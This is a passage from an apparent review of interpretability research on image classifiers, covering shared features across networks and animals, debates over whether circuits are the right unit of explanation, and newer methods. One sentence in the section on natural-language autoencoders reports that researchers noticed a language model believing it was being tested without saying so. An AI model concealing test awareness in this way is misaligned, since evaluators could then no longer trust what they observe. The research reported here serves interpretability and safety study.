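*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight models that differ much more from one another. Five analyse pictures: three versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, trained with class labels, captions or no labels. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce pictures.

The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with one GAN, ran them through the other models, and correlated the units' responses position by position. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five best matches. They counted a GAN unit as shared if it had such a match in every model being compared, then grouped near-duplicates into concepts.

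Around 50 concepts typically emerged. For ImageNet's "tench" class, whose photographs often show someone holding the fish, they included heads, hands, shirts and fish, as well as contours and shading. Fifty is few for models with thousands of units, but a concept had to appear in every model.

Under the rule for choosing pairs, the most strongly correlated pair of units always passes, however weak its correlation, so the rule can produce matches between networks that have little in common. A match across five different models is much less likely to arise by chance.

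In addition to measuring correlation, the study examined matched units using generated pictures. One model in each comparison generates pictures, so the researchers could produce several that excite the same matched pair. In one case, these pictures showed that the units detect the colour red and not hats. The same kind of check is needed for the fur and dog-body example.

They warned that some matches may still be spurious. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a unit in each of two models responded where the tongue would normally be. Since the two units responded in the same place, they may well share a feature, but "tongue" is too simple a label for it.

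The method failed on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since shown matched neurons in diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP at five sizes, the largest with about 4 billion weights. Its pictures are qualitative examples, so they are better evidence that matches exist than that matches are common.

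*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares directions instead of neurons. Its method learns one set of features for several models, with a separate decoder for each:

Â_j = Z D_j

Z contains the strength of each shared feature in each picture, D_j contains the features' directions in model j, and Â_j is the reconstruction of that model's activity. A feature can therefore be a single neuron in one model and a mixture of neurons in another, which avoids the problem with the cat feature above. But training favors any feature that helps reconstruct all the models' activity, so if a fur feature in one model usually responds to the same pictures as a dog-body feature in another, a single learned feature might cover both. The method also doesn't compare the connections that produce the features.

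### Curve detectors and curve circuits in transformers

Curve detectors provide a stronger test because researchers can draw the curves that should activate them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes such a test on sparse autoencoder features from a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The researchers drew a curve in every patch of an image, varied its angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's highest response at each angle. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range, much as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do.

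This is good evidence for a shared kind of feature in two very different designs. But the features are probably not identical. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, while a patch in this transformer is only 16 pixels wide. Across one patch, such a curve departs from a straight line by

60 − √(60² − 8²) ≈ 0.5 pixels

so it would look almost straight. The transformer's features must respond to much tighter curves if they detect curvature within a patch.

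Some of the transformer's other early features have no close counterpart in InceptionV1. Several respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the picture shows. They rely on the position vectors in a transformer's input, which InceptionV1 lacks.

Kim and colleagues also traced a circuit for a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and both line and simple curve detectors feed the final feature. InceptionV1 also builds lines from contrasts and curves from lines, and the researchers call the two circuits mechanistically similar. They give one more example each from DINOv2 and CLIP, in which lines at different angles combine into curves.

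These circuits contain the same kinds of features in the same order, which is a weaker similarity than having the same connections. The argument for InceptionV1's curve circuit depends on weights arranged along an arc, but the edges of the transformer circuits don't include spatial layout. Almost any network that detects curves could be expected to detect lines first, so the shared order alone is weak evidence that the circuits match.

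### Differences between three transformers

Networks might share features but place them at different depths. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues compared CLIP, DINO and a supervised vision transformer by adding up the weights between learned features, layer by layer. They used transcoder weights adjusted for how often the features are active together.

| Model | Training | Strongest connections |
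|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | Among deep layers |
| DINO | Pictures without labels | Between shallow and middle layers |
| Supervised transformer | Pictures with class labels | Between neighbouring layers |

Chen and colleagues also drew a circuit for cats in each model. The supervised transformer already had a "cat" feature in layer 8, while DINO's strongest connections involved simpler features such as colours and textures. They suggest that this explains why DINO works well for tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, and why CLIP generalises well to new tasks.

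These explanations fit what people already knew about the models, but the comparison doesn't test them. It includes only one model of each kind, and CLIP's training differed in its pictures as well as its use of captions. Each model also had its own transcoder, and retraining a transcoder can change the features it learns. Comparing two supervised transformers with different starting weights would show how large a difference to expect by chance. Differences in depth also don't rule out shared circuits, because two networks could detect a cat by combining the same features in different layers.

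### A prediction about animal brains

Animal vision is a separate test of universality because brains are structured differently from artificial networks and don't learn from ImageNet. Olah and colleagues noted that curve detectors are believed to exist in biological networks too. Neurophysiologists have recorded curvature-selective cells in macaque monkeys, for example in area V4 of the visual cortex. These recordings support a shared feature, but they don't show which earlier cells provide its inputs. They also don't confirm a prediction from artificial networks, since neuroscientists already knew about such cells.

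High-low frequency detectors offered a better test. Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that brains might contain them, although nobody had found them there. Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the first visual area of the mouse cortex. They recorded thousands of neurons while awake mice viewed 5,100 ImageNet photographs. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, and used it to make images for the same neurons the next day.

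For each neuron, the researchers optimized an image predicted to excite it most, much as in feature visualization. They then made 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85 percent of that response. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced about 75 percent of the response to the best image, so the predictions were fairly accurate.

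The images showed that many neurons divide the area they respond to into two parts. The neuron prefers a fixed pattern in one part and responds to almost any piece of a preferred texture in the other. When the researchers built new images according to this description, the neurons responded 86 percent as strongly as they did to the original varied images, compared with only 31 percent for images made from one texture throughout.

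In about 77 percent of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the part with the movable texture preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Fewer than 5 percent showed the opposite. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with different striped patterns and used the predictive network to estimate the neurons' responses. Nearly all the neurons preferred images that contained a boundary. For 39 percent, the stripes on either side of the preferred boundary differed only in fineness, for 22 percent only in angle, and for 38 percent in both.

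Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that both help find the boundaries of objects. The resemblance is substantial, since both respond to fine detail next to coarser detail and tolerate changes in the position of the fine texture. The method did not search specifically for frequency contrasts, which is also encouraging.

But the match is only partial, because the mouse neurons are more selective. A pure high-low frequency detector should respond to many different patterns as long as one side is fine and the other coarse. In the mouse neurons, replacing the fixed pattern with pieces of random photographs reduced responses to 55 percent, and replacing the preferred texture with another neuron's texture reduced them to 74 percent. The predicted responses to natural photographs also correlated only weakly with fineness, with median correlations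 of 0.09 for the texture side and −0.14 for the fixed side.

Ding and colleagues also found some evidence about wiring in a dataset that combines recordings of mouse neurons with a map of their connections made by microscopy. They studied 19 neurons and 570 of the neurons that receive their signals. The receiving neurons tended to respond to a wider variety of images than the neurons that signalled to them. This difference was slightly larger for connected pairs than for nearby unconnected pairs (0.16 compared with 0.14 on the researchers' scale).

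This result fits the general idea that neurons build tolerant detectors out of more selective ones. It doesn't show that mice build these detectors the way InceptionV1 does. The analysis covered only excitatory neurons, so it couldn't have found a counterpart to the inhibitory half of InceptionV1's circuit.

It is also unclear whether the finding extends to primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice have no texture-independent way to separate an object from its background, and that recordings from three areas of their visual cortex showed no signal that would support one. Neurons that prefer particular textures could still respond to boundaries in a mouse that lacks this ability. Ding and colleagues consider a comparison with other species important.

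### Support for shared features and shared circuits

The evidence for shared features is stronger than the evidence for shared circuits. It is strongest for curve detectors, because researchers have tested them with drawings in both a convolutional network and a transformer. High-low frequency detectors appear in several convolutional networks and have a partial counterpart in mice. For objects and their parts, most of the evidence is still correlated activity. The evidence about circuits comes from a few examples, and none of these comparisons measures how similar the connections are across a whole family of features.

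Shared training images may explain some of the agreement. The four networks in *Convergent Learning* were all trained on ImageNet, as were six of the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons*. CLIP was trained on other images, but Kim and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders for CLIP on ImageNet, so the autoencoders learned features useful for describing ImageNet photographs.

Training on ImageNet can't fully explain why curve detectors or similar low-level features form, since they also appear in networks trained on Places365 and in mice. But indoor scenes, animals and landscapes all contain edges, curves and changes in texture. An explanation of a curve detector may therefore carry over quite well from one photograph classifier to another, but a network trained on something very different, such as medical scans, might need other features.

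## Whether the circuit is the right unit of explanation

A catalogue of circuits might not explain what a classifier does with a photograph, even if the same curve circuit formed in every image classifier. Some researchers think small groups of connected features are the only safe starting point. Others think these groups are too small to matter, or that networks are better divided in another way.

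### The case for starting small

In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way to tell a good result from a bad one. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, but both mainly measure whether a method is useful, and a useful method can still give a false account of a network. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that evidence could disprove. It is hard even to say what the interesting claims about a whole network would be, but a circuit of a few features is small enough to make claims that can be checked. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, a − b), where a is the evidence for a curve and b is the evidence for its mirror image. A one-line proof shows that this neuron fires only when a exceeds b, whatever the image.

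Olah later compared claims about circuits to the axioms of mathematics and the machine instructions of a computer program. Mathematicians rarely reason from axioms, and programmers rarely write machine instructions, but both can use them to settle a dispute. On this view, researchers would eventually work mostly with larger abstractions and use circuits to check them.

He argues against starting with the larger abstractions because it's easy to find evidence for whatever one expects. Researchers often look for such abstractions with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's neurons trained to predict a label such as "dog". Suppose one layer has separate detectors for snouts, eyes and fur, and the next layer combines them into a dog-head detector. A probe on the earlier layer can add up the outputs of the three detectors and predict "dog" when the total is high, which will be right for nearly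 every photograph. The researcher may conclude that this layer detects dogs, although the network hasn't yet combined the parts and may never use that particular sum. The probe would also predict "dog" for a picture with a snout, eyes and fur scattered about, but the dog-head detector might not respond if it needs the parts in the right places. The probe shows that the layer contains the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires examining what the later neurons take as input.

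### The car circuit reconsidered

Small circuits can mislead people in the same way. In the best-known example of superposition in InceptionV1, a car detector in mixed4c seems to spread its output over several dog neurons in the next layer. Nick Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took the combination of dog neurons to be a hidden car feature that later neurons would read back out. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls this interpretation an error. He reports that nothing reads that combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization. He never saw a second example and knows of no published one. If he is right, the direction that explains the car neuron's outgoing weights is similar to the probe's dog detector, in that people can calculate it from the layer but the network does not use it.

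Cammarata also thinks that flaws in InceptionV1's design, not superposition, explain why its later layers are hard to interpret. The original researchers found almost no interpretable neurons at the very end of the network. When he added later designers' improvements for helping deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training images, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things, but they were coarser. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

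This is good evidence that unreadable neurons aren't inevitable in an image classifier. It is weaker evidence about why the original network has them, since the improved networks may have learned different features. Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its least legible neurons had spread into neighbouring meanings rather than arbitrary ones. But he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and people's confidence in their labels has been a poor indicator of whether they understand a feature. The toy networks that store five features in two dimensions still show that superposition can happen.

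The episode gives mixed support to the argument about foundations. The claim about the car circuit was specific enough for someone to check and reject, as Olah and colleagues had promised. But it stood for six years in the essay that founded the programme, and it helped persuade much of the field that networks are tangled.

### Organs above circuits

*Branch Specialization* compares most of the circuits work to the study of tiny veins, and asks whether a network has anything like a heart or a brain region. Many of the most useful ideas in anatomy concern these larger structures. An organ is useful in an explanation because we can say what it does without listing its cells. Knowing that the heart pumps blood, for example, lets us predict what will happen if it stops. A counterpart in InceptionV1 might be a large group of features that we could describe as finding the boundaries of objects,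 if that description correctly predicted what the network would get wrong without them.

Olah expects such groups to be visible in the weights, as long as features connect more strongly to related features than to unrelated ones. He suspects that superposition hides them in later layers. If features from different groups share neurons, a map of the connections between neurons will join largely unrelated groups and obscure the boundaries between them.

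Cammarata's results weaken this argument for InceptionV1. If superposition isn't why the later layers are hard to read, it can't explain why researchers have found so little organization there. Either the design flaws also hide the organs, or the organs don't exist. Researchers could test this fairly directly by labeling the late neurons in his improved networks and checking whether neurons for related things connect mainly to each other.

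### Whether small truths add up

Olah acknowledged that the approach is difficult to scale in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He put the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood at about 50,000 weights. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many, and even InceptionV1 has more than a hundred times as many weights as that circuit. He hoped to close the gap with recurring motifs, larger structures built on top of circuits and, if the stakes were high enough, a great deal of human labour.

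More labour may not be enough, because small errors accumulate. Suppose that 100 circuits contribute to an answer and that our description of each is right for 99 pictures in 100. If the errors are independent, all 100 descriptions are right for only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent of pictures. A real network probably tolerates many such errors, but studying its circuits one at a time won't tell us which ones matter. Nor will it tell us what the unexplained weights do. Someone who claims to understand 95 percent of a classifier could test this by rebuilding only that part and measuring how much accuracy is lost. The hand-written curve circuit passed a test like this for one family of features, but a whole classifier would be a far harder case.

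Another objection, raised soon after the 2020 essay, is that very deep networks may not assemble parts at all. If each block of a residual network adds only a small correction to the running total, the network might gradually shift a picture's representation towards "dog", without any single layer combining snout, eyes and fur into a head. The two accounts differ on what should happen when a block is removed. If ten blocks each add a tenth of the evidence for a dog, removing one block removes a tenth of the evidence. If a later block needs a snout detector from an earlier one, removing the earlier block could eliminate nearly all of the evidence.

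There is evidence for both the gradual account and circuits. Networks often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and many of the strongest edges in vision-transformer circuits join nearly identical features in successive layers. Both findings fit the gradual account. But the same transformers also build curve features from lines, and apple features from colour and roundness. Like ResNets, they add corrections to a running total. Gradual change in that total doesn't rule out circuits, because each correction can come from a few identifiable features.

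### The objection from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that bottom-up explanation can work even in principle. They think large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the mind, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that the parts don't show on their own. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the activity of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that because a large model's weights fill terabytes, an explanation short enough to keep in mind must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which the model is most likely to do harm.

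They also point to the field's record. Their example from vision is feature visualization, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things and visualizations that nobody has hand-picked tend to be abstract and strange. This is a fair criticism of treating visualizations as proof. But they go too far when they describe the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent, since feature visualizations did help people predict how InceptionV1's neurons respond.

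Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This argument supports trying but doesn't show that interpretability succeeds, and Potts concedes that the field has no clear success in AI safety. A further reply is that a classifier learns from pictures in which wheels, faces and edges recur in similar forms, so there is some reason to expect recurring parts in its weights too.

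The argument about length is weaker than it looks. Programmers maintain software that none of them could summarise in a paragraph, because they can look up the part they need. An explanation of a network could work the same way if the parts are separate enough to read on their own. The real disagreement is about whether they are, and no general argument about complexity will settle it.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a tidy mechanism misses the exceptions, while Olah argues that a microscopic theory is useful because it can explain them. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas well without mentioning single molecules, but it fails when the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen requires a theory of molecules. Similarly, "CLIP recognises the object in the picture" is a good summary of what that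 image model does until the picture contains a misleading word. Researchers reduced these errors by finding the connections that carry the effect of text, which gives some support to Olah's side.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead from representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds the pattern associated with a property such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses that pattern. If this changes the behaviour, it is better evidence that the network uses the pattern than a probe gives. The method doesn't explain how the network computes the pattern or what else depends on it.

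### Several explanations for one behaviour

Hadad and colleagues' toy network contained two separate circuits that each reproduced its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple circuits of this kind in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They then ran, one at a time, every subgraph that could carry a signal from input to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

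For each circuit, they also counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of its two inputs, so that it is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both readings fit all its activity, but they imply different computations in the next layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

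Starting from the algorithm didn't produce a single explanation either. The researchers wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons where swapping activity between inputs had the effects that one of the algorithms predicts. This test is stricter because it involves interventions, but they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. A classifier with 1,000 classes might therefore have fewer interpretations, since it has to use its neurons efficiently. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

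These results are most damaging to circuits defined as any subset of a network that can perform the task by itself. For the curve circuit of InceptionV1, researchers instead described the largest weights the network has, and checked the features at both ends with drawings and photographs. Those weights would still exist even if another subgraph produced the same output. The ambiguity about interpretation is harder to avoid, because a neuron's label depends partly on which levels of activity we count as a response, and the curve detectors' weakest responses are the least understood.

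Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network well enough, even if it isn't unique. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities but give the same predictions. Another response is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't yield a unique explanation in the paper's experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one extra node.

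*Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a forum essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), makes a similar point. The writer set out to treat circuits as things that compete and survive during training, and at first considered the question of where one circuit ends and the next begins a detail, but came to think it was the main problem. A theory of how circuits combine does need some way to count them.

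### Curved shapes in place of directions

Some researchers would keep the connections in a circuit but use manifolds as its nodes instead of single directions. A manifold here is a curved surface or loop in the space of a layer's activity. For example, if we rotate a drawn curve through a full turn, the activity of a layer with curve detectors changes smoothly and returns to where it began, tracing a closed loop. On this view, the network represents a single variable, the curve's angle, and each of the ten detectors responds to part of its range.

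*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the shape of this loop in InceptionV1. Any smooth loop is a sum of waves:

m(θ) = c + Σ_k (a_k cos kθ + b_k sin kθ)

Here θ is the angle of the curve, c is a fixed point, and a_k and b_k are directions in the layer's activity. The wave with k = 1 completes one cycle per turn and traces a flat circle or ellipse. The wave with k = 2 completes two cycles, so it has the same value for a curve and for its opposite. The table gives the share of the variation in each wave, in percent:

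| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Loop recovered with a sparse dictionary | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |

A flat circle would have 100 percent of its variation in the first column. Noise can't explain the rest, because a circle with added noise had hundreds of times less variation at k = 2 and k = 3. The loop therefore bends through several dimensions.

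The loop describes the family more exactly than a list of ten angles does, but that doesn't show that the loop, rather than the individual detector, is the right unit of explanation. Detectors that each respond to a narrow range of angles would produce the higher-frequency waves by themselves, because narrow bell-shaped responses contain them. Both descriptions give the same activity for the layer, but the loop makes it easier to describe angles between those of two detectors.

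Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, studied how sparse autoencoders break up such shapes. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three outcomes on artificial data. The autoencoder's dictionary may give every small stretch of the shape its own feature, which is called shattering. It may use a few shared features as coordinates for the whole shape. Or it may fall between the two, with each feature covering a region and neighbouring regions sharing some features, which is called dilution. Real networks showed dilution, and so would a dictionary made of InceptionV1's curve neurons. Goodfire's researchers then grouped features that tend to be active in related patterns and recovered several shapes from a language model, including one for temperature that runs from cold to extreme heat.

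Finding the shapes is, in their words, "only half the battle", because one also has to explain what the network computes with them. The circuits programme has already done some of this for curves. The weights from early to late curve detectors depend mainly on the angle between the two, so a single rule about relative angle describes how the early loop of detectors affects the late one. Treating manifolds as the units would change what a circuit connects and might make circuits shorter to describe, but circuits would still be needed to explain the computation.

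### Dividing the weights instead of the activity

Parameter decomposition is a larger break with the 2020 definition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that methods based on activity have no standard way to factor a model into reusable mechanisms, because features can split and the geometry between them often goes unexplained. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, so one might look for the mechanisms there.

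The method writes each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U, so it resembles a single edge of a circuit together with the features at its ends. A matrix can be split into such terms in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four. The terms must add up to the original weights, and removing any combination of inactive terms must leave the output unchanged. Each term should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few terms as possible.

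For example, suppose a layer passes on two signals unchanged, one for wheels and one for windows. We could split its weights into a wheel term and a window term, or into a term that sends the average of the two signals to both outputs and a term that adds half their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both splits add up to the same weights. For a picture with a wheel of strength 1 and no window, the terms of the first split give (1, 0) and (0, 0), so we can remove the window term without changing the output. The terms of the second give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and we need both. If wheels and windows often appear separately, the conditions favour the first split, which is also the one a person would choose.

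The earliest version of the method stored a full copy of the network's weights for every component, which took a lot of memory, and researchers had to guess how many components each input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the full copies with the simple terms above and trained a second network to predict which ones matter for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps the requirement that every subset containing the important components reproduce the output. This requirement is stricter than testing whether one chosen circuit works alone, and it should rule out some of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, though more than one may remain.

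By mid-2026, researchers had used the approach on a language model with four blocks and 28 million weights, excluding word embeddings. InceptionV1 has about a quarter as many, so size alone shouldn't prevent a similar study. Its curve circuit would be a useful test because researchers already know a good deal about what the terms should look like.

### Descriptions in words

The alternative furthest from circuits doesn't divide a network into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely. The descriptions became more informative during training in three models, and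 they helped the researchers notice when a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The reward doesn't directly require a description to be true, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Even a true description has the same limit as a probe. It can show that a layer holds information about a dog, but not how the network computed that information or whether a later layer uses it. So far the method applies only to language models, and it explains something different from what the curve circuit explains.

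### Where the programme's founders stand

The people who began the circuits work now lean in different directions, mostly because of language models. Olah's team at Anthropic spent years trying to explain such models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, which has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models at other levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*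 (2025).

Both teams had to choose what to do about models thousands of times larger than InceptionV1, with safety problems that need attention now, so neither decision is evidence that studying image circuits was a mistake. The decisions do count against the expectation that careful work on small parts would lead to a full account of the largest models within a few years.

Cammarata has become more optimistic about circuits. He thinks that a network's own neurons are its natural parts, and that researchers turned to learned dictionaries because of a mistake. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finding that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In a forum reply (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*), testingthewaters (2026) noted their result that removing the weakest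 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9 percent, but warned that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to private models with unpublished designs.

### What a theory of larger structure would have to predict

If circuits do combine into organs, a theory of those organs should predict things that a list of circuits doesn't. Olah's example is the induction head, a kind of attention head in language models that continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. When these heads form, the whole model's error drops suddenly, so a small mechanism explains a visible bump in the training curve. Olah speculates that many circuits reduce the error in this way, and that complicated ones can't form until simpler ones exist. A theory would then describe which circuits depend on which, how much of the network's capacity each takes up and how much each reduces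 the error. Researchers might use it to work out how a network learns and how much it gains from being larger.

For an image classifier, this would mean predicting which groups of features will form before anyone trains it. In the closest attempt so far, researchers correctly predicted that a network with four branches would sort its early features by colour and fineness. They didn't predict when during training the groups would form, or which images the network would misclassify if one group were removed.

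A good theory of a model's circuits should also predict the model's mistakes. If a classifier has one group of features for birds and another for backgrounds, the strength of the connections between the groups should indicate how often it will mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. Researchers could compute this predicted error rate from the weights and the features' activations on ordinary training images, then test it on a few hundred photographs of ducks on grass.
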